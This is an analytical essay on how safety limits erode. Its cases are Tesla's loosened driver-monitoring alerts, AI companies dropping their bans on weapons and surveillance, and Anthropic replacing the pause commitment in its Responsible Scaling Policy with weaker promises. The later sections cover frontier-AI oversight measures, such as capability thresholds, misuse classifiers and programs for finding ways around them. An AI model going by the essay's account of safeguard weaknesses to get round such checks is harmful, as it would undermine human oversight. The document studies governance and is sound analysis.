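The 2025 update could have provided a better test. Tesla relaxed monitoring only in cars with its newer computer, so the company could compare how crash rates changed in those cars and in older ones. The result would be hard to interpret if the update also changed how the newer cars drove. Tesla could have avoided this problem by giving every car the same driving software and randomly assigning each one the old or new alerts. This needn't have exposed anyone to extra risk, because Tesla would otherwise have loosened the alerts for everybody.

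Suppose serious crashes happen once every 5 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in that rate, such a trial would need just over 2 billion miles of driving in each group, enough for about 430 crashes in the group with the old alerts. For both groups together, that is about 1,500 miles for each of the 2.9 million cars covered by NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). An outside researcher could hardly run this trial, but Tesla could. Tesla could also get faster results by measuring how long drivers take to respond to the software's mistakes.

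The public data falls far short of this. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles their systems drive, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. The letter says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts its crash details. That November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the redacted records. Without mileage or an account of what the drivers were doing, the public can't tell whether the looser alerts contributed to these crashes.

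### How other makers handled the same problem

General Motors launched its Super Cruise system in 2017 with two limits that Autopilot lacked. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the system worked only on divided highways that GM had mapped, and an infrared camera on the steering column checked whether they were watching the road. GM has since loosened the first limit, from about 130,000 miles of road to several hundred thousand, but it has kept the camera. In October 2025 it announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers look away on highways, which would change the driver's role openly rather than through a quiet change to the alerts.

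Ford's BlueCruise, which followed in 2021, uses a similar combination of approved highways and an infrared camera. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 revealed weaknesses in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order companies to change anything, reported on both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

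In the first, in San Antonio, a Ford going about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped on the highway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's screen. The monitoring system timed each glance away but restarted the timer whenever the driver looked briefly at the road, so a long series of glances didn't trigger an adequate warning. In the second, in Philadelphia, the Ford was going 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. The Ford's driver was drunk and had probably been using a phone. The camera could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. In both cases, the car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier.

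Ford's design was consistent with the industry's own standards. Under the voluntary principles of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a warning should continue until the driver has re-engaged "based on the system design", for example by looking back at the road. This wording lets each carmaker decide how long a look is enough.

Mercedes-Benz took on more of the responsibility. German regulators approved its Drive Pilot as a Level 3 system in December 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. Drivers could watch a film on certain highways, initially at up to about 40 mph, as long as they were ready to take over when asked. The company said it was responsible for the driving while the system was on. But in January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.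 Mercedes turned to a more capable Level 2 system. It had kept the limits on Drive Pilot, but the product didn't sell well enough with them.

Google abandoned the idea of handing control back to a driver before it had a product to sell. Around 2013 it lent employees cars with a highway-driving system, and they promised to pay attention. Cameras in the cars recorded people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving company, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that they found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of what was happening around them. Google went on to work on cars that would not need a driver.

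Waymo has kept to that decision. By May 2026 its driverless taxis operated in 11 US metropolitan areas. The decision limits one kind of product, but it led Google to build a more autonomous one. The company learned that people wouldn't supervise reliably, so it removed the need for supervision and took on the harder job of showing that the car was safe on its own. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and publishes the results with outside researchers. Its cars create other problems, though. The senators' letter cites Texas officials who said five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers at a shooting.

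| Product | Where it drives | What the driver must do | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | Most roads | Watch the road | Instruction kept, enforcement relaxed |
| GM Super Cruise | Mapped highways | Watch the road, hands optional | Many more roads, camera kept |
| Ford BlueCruise | Approved highways | Watch the road, hands optional | Kept, but weak against repeated glances and phones |
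| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Some highways, at limited speeds | Be ready to take over | Kept until Mercedes dropped it from the revised S-Class |
| Waymo | Defined service areas | Nothing | No handover to a driver since the early tests |

These five cases show that the market didn't force every carmaker to do what Tesla did. For years, GM sold American drivers cars with a system that tracked their eyes and worked only on certain roads. The cases also show that a driver-facing camera isn't enough, since BlueCruise had one. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring with few restrictions on where drivers could use Autopilot. That finding was about Autopilot's design before the 2023 recall.

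Five cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most. Google could afford to spend years on research without selling a car, while Tesla charges for FSD every month and has promised its investors full autonomy. GM's customers may be less interested in testing the system's limits. Crash totals don't help much, because Super Cruise operates on easier roads and carmakers learn about crashes in different ways. A company with good crash reporting could look more dangerous than one that misses most of its crashes. Ford's cars, for example, did not automatically report that an airbag had inflated.

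### What outsiders changed

The NTSB has been asking for better driver monitoring for nine years. After the 2016 crash in Florida, it recommended that six carmakers restrict their systems to suitable roads and find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention. All but Tesla replied. The board also asked the government in 2017 to define what data these systems should record, and in 2020 to develop standards for driver monitoring and then require them. In March 2026 it closed the 2017 requests, judging the response unacceptable. It replaced the 2020 requests with a more specific one, for monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked Ford to make these changes in new cars. At that point the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring.

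NHTSA can seek recalls, and its Autopilot investigation led to the clearest tightening in Tesla's history. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, including 13 fatal ones, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 109 cases, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. The drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks but often braked late or not at all. This is strong evidence that the checks failed in those crashes, but it doesn't show how often they failed overall, because the analysis leaves out drivers who looked up in time.

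NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 99%, as having received the new software by the end of 2025. But it is uncertain whether the update worked. In April 2024 the agency opened a second investigation after 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that when testers covered the camera, the warnings began no differently, as far as they could find, after the update than before it. One of the new features was optional, and a driver could turn it off while driving.

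Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that the recall added. A software fix is as easy to change later as it is to distribute, so a regulator has to keep checking it. The second investigation was still open in May 2026. Its request for information covers Autopilot but excludes FSD, where Tesla made the later changes.

Insurers have tried to influence buyers instead. In March 2024 the IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation, which favor systems that monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate their alerts and lock out drivers who misuse them. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise. Super Cruise was rated marginal, and only one system, from Lexus, was rated acceptable. The ratings have no legal force, but they give carmakers a public target stricter than US law. The NTSB cited the institute's testing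 and Europe's as a reason for the government to set a standard.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with its product names, and Tesla later added "Supervised" to FSD's name. NHTSA also noted that other carmakers used cautious words such as "assist", while "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Two months later the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its license to sell cars in the state.

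The pressure led Tesla to drop a misleading word, but drivers may not have a better idea of what the car can do. An April 2026 update renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. If anything, the new name implies more capability than the old one.

European regulators have more leverage because carmakers need their approval before selling a system. In the United States, companies certify their own cars and NHTSA intervenes later. A UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, requires physical tests and an audit of the system's design. Carmakers can seek an exemption for new technology the rules don't yet allow, as Tesla did for FSD. The Dutch authority approved it in April 2026, followed by Lithuania and, by October, other EU countries.

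Tesla's *Article 39* evidence for its application includes 793,000 miles of its own test driving in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. By comparison, an average American driver would have about a one-in-six chance of covering the same distance without a crash. This estimate uses the US average that Osmonbekov cites, which is roughly one crash every 460,000 miles. The people supervising FSD in Tesla's engineering fleet were also probably more attentive than ordinary customers.

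Regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden also received Tesla's disputed safety statistics, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). Landes points out in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that the Dutch authority approved FSD without publishing an independent analysis of crash rates. In a letter to the European Commission, ETSC called it premature to allow hands-free driving by exemption while the experts drafting the rules still disagreed about whether it was desirable.

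Germany obtained two concessions from Tesla in the autumn. After the German transport ministry said the name Full Self-Driving was misleading, Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving across Europe, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also agreed that the car would exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, while the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed 50%. In return, Germany promised to support approval across the EU. Tesla accepted these terms while it still needed Germany's support, and it kept selling the system as Full Self-Driving in the United States, where it needed no approval.

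## The record of published principles on weapons and surveillance

AI companies have published principles that rule out whole kinds of use, mainly weapons and surveillance. Google, OpenAI and Meta have each loosened such a limit since the start of 2024. Some narrower pledges about face recognition and robots have lasted longer.

### Google's four exclusions

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, and it expected the $9 million job to grow to $250 million a year. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees then signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and that at least a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told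 her staff that the company would not renew the contract.

Six days later Google published seven principles for its AI work and listed four applications it would not pursue. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but it also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. That October it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

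On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. The table compares each exclusion with the closest passage in the replacement text, Google's *AI Principles*.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Closest wording in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where the risk was material, benefits had to "substantially outweigh the risks" | Deploying AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | The test survives as an aim, without the ban |
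| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | None | Removed |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | A general aim of promoting privacy and security | Removed |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Appropriate oversight and due diligence, to align with "user goals" as well as with law and rights | A ban became a procedure |

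Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, a research scientist at the laboratory until June 2026, replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this can't be true, since Hassabis himself had announced the changes. Hassabis has a point about the first exclusion, which always involved weighing benefits against risks. But the other three applied regardless of the benefits, and Google gave up that commitment.

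The weapons exclusion covered less than it seemed to. A general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini arguably doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, even if an army uses it to choose targets. The 2018 list also didn't stop Google from giving up control over how customers used its services. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel that barred them from denying service to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

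Google explained the 2025 change in *Responsible AI*, a post by Hassabis and another executive. The post said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks. It also said that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Three US senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025) that the post never mentioned removing the exclusions.

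None of these reasons is evidence that AI weapons or surveillance had become less dangerous, so by the test of evidence about risk, this was erosion. The common frameworks could count as a replacement safeguard, but they are mostly guidance on managing risk and don't forbid companies from building weapons.

That test doesn't fit the weapons clause perfectly, because whether to help arm a democracy is partly a moral question, and Google's leaders could have changed their minds about it without new data. It is harder to see why defending democracy would require surveillance that violates international norms, and Google's post doesn't explain why the company also removed that exclusion.

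### The drone-swarm contest

A year after deleting the list, Google still turned down some weapons work. Its entry was among those selected in a $100 million Pentagon contest to let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice, but Google withdrew on February 11, 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the winning technology to improve the "lethality and effectiveness" of its drones, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

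Google may have withdrawn for reasons other than the review. It told the government it lacked resources, and told Bloomberg it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. A longer copy of the story, UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds that Google's spokesperson didn't address questions about the review and that several employees on the project were disappointed. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies chosen to compete. Anthropic had also applied, after deciding that its proposal didn't cross its red lines on autonomous weapons.

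If the review did stop the project, internal procedures can sometimes restrain a company even after it has dropped its published limit. But outsiders can't hold Google to a rule they can't read, and the review took effect only after Google had submitted an entry.

Google seems to have kept a distinction between custom and general-purpose work. Its 2018 principles listed this as one factor to weigh, and the 2025 post repeated it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and its spokesperson stressed that the agreement did not include building custom models. The distinction offers less protection as general-purpose models improve, because customers need less custom work to do something dangerous.

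### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's usage policy used to forbid both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the second phrase without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still told users not to harm others and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

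OpenAI first said that it had rewritten the policy for clarity. According to Verdict, it later explained that it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This is a reasonable argument for a revision, because protecting software is far from what most people fear about military AI, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons directly. By that October OpenAI was seeking military customers, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024).

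Meta kept its ban on military use but made exceptions to it, so someone who read only the policy would think the limit had not changed. In November 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Meta's Llama models. The partners included Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to the Deccan Herald. Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In September 2025, Meta extended access to more US allies.

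Anyone can download and copy Llama, so Meta can't easily enforce its policy. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that China had adapted Llama for military use, according to BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy*. The report can't have been the main cause of Meta's change, since arranging partnerships with large defense contractors takes more than three days. But it supports the argument that the ban restrained American contractors, who care about license terms, more than it restrained a foreign army. That is a good reason to doubt the ban was useful, though Meta didn't show that the exceptions were safe.

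### Police face recognition and armed robots

Axon sells body cameras and Tasers to police forces. In 2019 it decided not to put face recognition on its cameras, after its ethics board found the technology too unreliable. In December 2025 it began testing face recognition cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras compare passersby with a list of 6,341 people the police have flagged, but do not alert the officer wearing the camera, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

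Axon's chief executive defends the change in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He says the technology wasn't ready in 2019 and that Axon's answer then was "not yet". He has also called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, told the Associated Press (via the Daily Herald) that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update.

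A trial could be part of a genuine revision, because Axon needs tests to find out whether the technology has improved. But this one scanned members of the public, who hadn't agreed to take part. Independent review beforehand would have made Axon's case stronger. Most of the ethics board had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan to develop drones armed with Tasers, so the people who had recommended the limit were no longer there to judge whether it was still needed.

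Amazon and Microsoft have kept their limits on police face recognition for longer. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition face-recognition software for a year. In 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. In early 2024, the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project involving Rekognition. Amazon said it had not relaxed the ban, which it described as covering face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. The ban doesn't cover other customers, and Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, began offering face recognition to homeowners in 2025.

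Microsoft promised in 2020 not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law based on human rights regulated it. Congress had passed no such law by May 2024, when Microsoft also banned US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

The robot makers' pledge has been harder to enforce. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so. One signatory was Unitree, a Chinese company that sells inexpensive robot dogs. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a military exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog, which press reports identified as a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. The denial could be true and Unitree could have kept its pledge, because a buyer can resell a robot or attach a gun to it. As of 2025, none of the six companies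 appears to have publicly withdrawn from the pledge.

### Why the large AI companies changed course

The Pentagon had wanted Google's help since 2017, so government demand alone doesn't explain when these limits changed. Donald Trump's return to office may have made refusal riskier. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google revised its principles a few weeks after its chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI and Meta had loosened their limits under Joe Biden, so the change of president can't explain the whole pattern.

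Rivals' contracts fit the dates better. OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024. That November, Meta opened Llama to defense work and Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir (*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*). Google followed three months later. This roughly fits the racing theory, although the theory doesn't explain why OpenAI moved first. Rivals' deals also made it less embarrassing to accept military work. By 2026, Google could point to similar Pentagon terms accepted by OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

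Google's employees had also lost much of their influence. Nolan reports that about a thousand people signed a letter against the 2026 Pentagon agreement, compared with over 4,000 in 2018, when the workforce was about half as large. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told her that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees resigned over the 2026 agreement, including DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Her campaign helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff, according to Breese, but it didn't change the military contracts.

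Employees' weaker position explains how Google could drop its limit better than it explains why Google wanted to. It also doesn't explain why the first large protest came fourteen months after Google removed the exclusions. People seem to mobilize more readily against a specific contract than against an edit to a web page, which gives a company reason to change the text first.

The companies say they came to believe that democracies need the best AI for their defense, and they may well mean it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people who had been wary of defense work, and Google had never rejected such work altogether. But sincere belief would not have required OpenAI and Google to change their policies so quietly. Most likely, the government demand had existed all along, and agreeing became easier as rivals made deals and employees lost leverage. A real change of view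 probably also contributed to the change in the weapons clause.

### What the surviving pledges had

| Limit | What happened | Importance to the company's business |
|---|---|---|
| Google's exclusions | Removed in 2025 | High, given the size of government cloud contracts |
| OpenAI's military ban | Narrowed to weapons and harm in 2024 | Potentially high, as a new market |
| Meta's military ban | Exceptions since 2024 | Little direct revenue, since Llama is free |
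| Axon's decision on body cameras | Trial began in 2025 | High, since police are its main customers |
| Amazon's police ban | Extended in 2021 | Low |
| Microsoft's police ban | Extended to another service in 2024 | Low |
| Robot makers' pledge | No known withdrawal by 2025, but weakly enforced | Probably low, since most buyers are civilian |

Most of the limits that lasted cost companies little revenue. Amazon and Microsoft earn very little from police face recognition compared with the rest of their cloud businesses, and they kept their bans even though police could buy the technology from competitors such as Clearview AI. Competition doesn't always force a company to give up a limit, at least when the company has little to gain by doing so. Meta is a partial exception because it loosened a limit that cost it little revenue, though it may have wanted the government's goodwill.

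It also matters who decides when a limit should end. Microsoft tied its ban to a national law, so anyone can check whether the condition has been met, and Microsoft can't meet it alone. Axon's condition was that the technology be ready, which Axon judged for itself. Google's principles had no condition, only a general promise to adapt.

A contract can strengthen a limit or prevent a company from enforcing one. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could do so because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Google had agreed in the Nimbus contract not to deny its services to particular government bodies.

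Even a contractual ban needs someone willing to enforce it. According to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes, the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred any use of the lab's technology for military or intelligence purposes. But the founders who had obtained that promise then worked for Google, so enforcing it would have meant challenging their own employer.

Seven cases are too few to show which of these features matters. An irrelevant trait present in exactly three of the seven would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the three lasting limits perfectly. Someone who considered twenty such traits, independent of one another, would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The features also overlap, since narrow limits tend to require little sacrifice.

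A pledge that nobody has much reason to break is also weak evidence of how companies would act under pressure. Companies that kept a limit after it became expensive would be better evidence. Google came closest when it gave up its bid for the $10 billion cloud contract in 2018, but it later deleted the exclusions it had adopted that year.

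## The record of promises to pause AI development

Keeping a promise to stop building more capable models could cost an AI company far more than a ban on selling face recognition to the police. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the promise in February 2026 without having had to act on it. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training anyway.

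### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's policy was the first safety framework, and it required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, the policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, and hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

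Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, so the company had to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough below the next capability threshold or the safeguards were in place.

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a buffer large enough that a model could be scaled up sixfold before it reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Version 2.0, which took effect the same day, extended the interval to six months and removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since hurrying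 made the tests worse and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Still, it had twice missed its own standard and then replaced it with one it could meet, much as NASA did with the shuttle's seals.

### The escape clause

Anthropic's promise to hold back had an exception from the start. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor's weak safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

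*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. One careless rival was therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to maintain its safeguards, and a company is most tempted to cut its precautions when it is racing such a rival.

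The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the pause to be binding, with some reason. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He was writing about the policy's first version, which had a narrow exception, but Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

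### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer implied that Anthropic would pause. One of the company's reasons was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too uncertain.

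This is a good argument for better tests but a weaker one for giving up the pause. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and it says they came at a reasonable cost. Such precautions would cost much more at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND that says security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to stop indefinitely.

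Anthropic also argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Governments had been slow to act, and no rule required its rivals to take the same precautions. If Anthropic paused while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats this argument but concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", which means the company gave up its promise before anyone could see what a pause would do.

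Its remaining reason points to a flaw in the original design. A company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause or pay for costly safeguards. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0.

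Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it was about to become burdensome, after other people had already acted on it. Time inconsistency would produce this timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many had relied on when making important decisions. Competition surely mattered too, but it explains the timing less well because Anthropic had faced close rivals for years.

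Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment counts as erosion if such a change has to be justified by evidence about the risk. Anthropic didn't argue that its models had become less dangerous. Evidence that its pause would make little difference to the total risk could also have justified a revision, but nobody had tried a pause, so Anthropic could only argue that this was true.

### What replaced the pause, and what stayed

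Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. The roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think these documents made up for some of what it had removed. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

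Their remaining objections are serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could use its retreat as an excuse for their own. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for safety work or required board approval for releases above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would depend on what rivals do, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

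Anthropic did not loosen the safeguards it already had in operation. It still promises protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those under ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the blocks. For models that could help experts develop new weapons, it promises to extend these protections to more kinds of use.

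Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Because this reasoning is about the risk itself, the change is easier to defend as a revision than the removal of the pause is, although the timing was convenient for Anthropic.

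The misuse safeguards probably lasted partly because Anthropic had already built them. Much of the work was done, and removing them would have been an obvious retreat. Anthropic had only promised to pause, and the sacrifices a pause would require were still ahead.

Later versions both tightened and loosened the policy. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began requiring public disclosure of redactions, but it also narrowed its promise of a fully unredacted report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards in October, almost three months early.

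### What companies promise if their rivals do less

Anthropic's current policy still contains promises to delay development. Under version 2 of the policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival failed to match them. It now begins with weaker promises and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

The condition attached to a promise matters even if every company is sincere. If two firms each promise to keep a limit until they see the other loosen it, both start by keeping it. If each instead promises to adopt the limit once it has strong evidence that the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

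Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic has no duty to delay if the race is close and even one competitor lacks strong safeguards. The policy says Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it could decide not to.

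OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses about competitors too.

| Policy | What rivals' conduct changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | May loosen its limits in an extreme emergency | Another developer threatens imminent catastrophe, and AI can help in defense |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Must press the US government to regulate |
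| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must delay if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are safer | Anthropic judges whether the situation applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones | Must confirm and announce this, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them | No specific trigger |

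OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the best of these escape clauses because outsiders would know if OpenAI used it, and the company would have to remain safer than the rival it was responding to. But OpenAI could still become much less safe while staying slightly safer than the least careful developer, and it would judge for itself whether the overall risk had risen. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is harder to hold the company to because it describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, so outsiders would struggle to tell when the company had used its exception.

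### The threshold for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, before safeguards are ready. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for this capability several times.

| Version | What counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
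| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified: the pace of AI progress must double, not just researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

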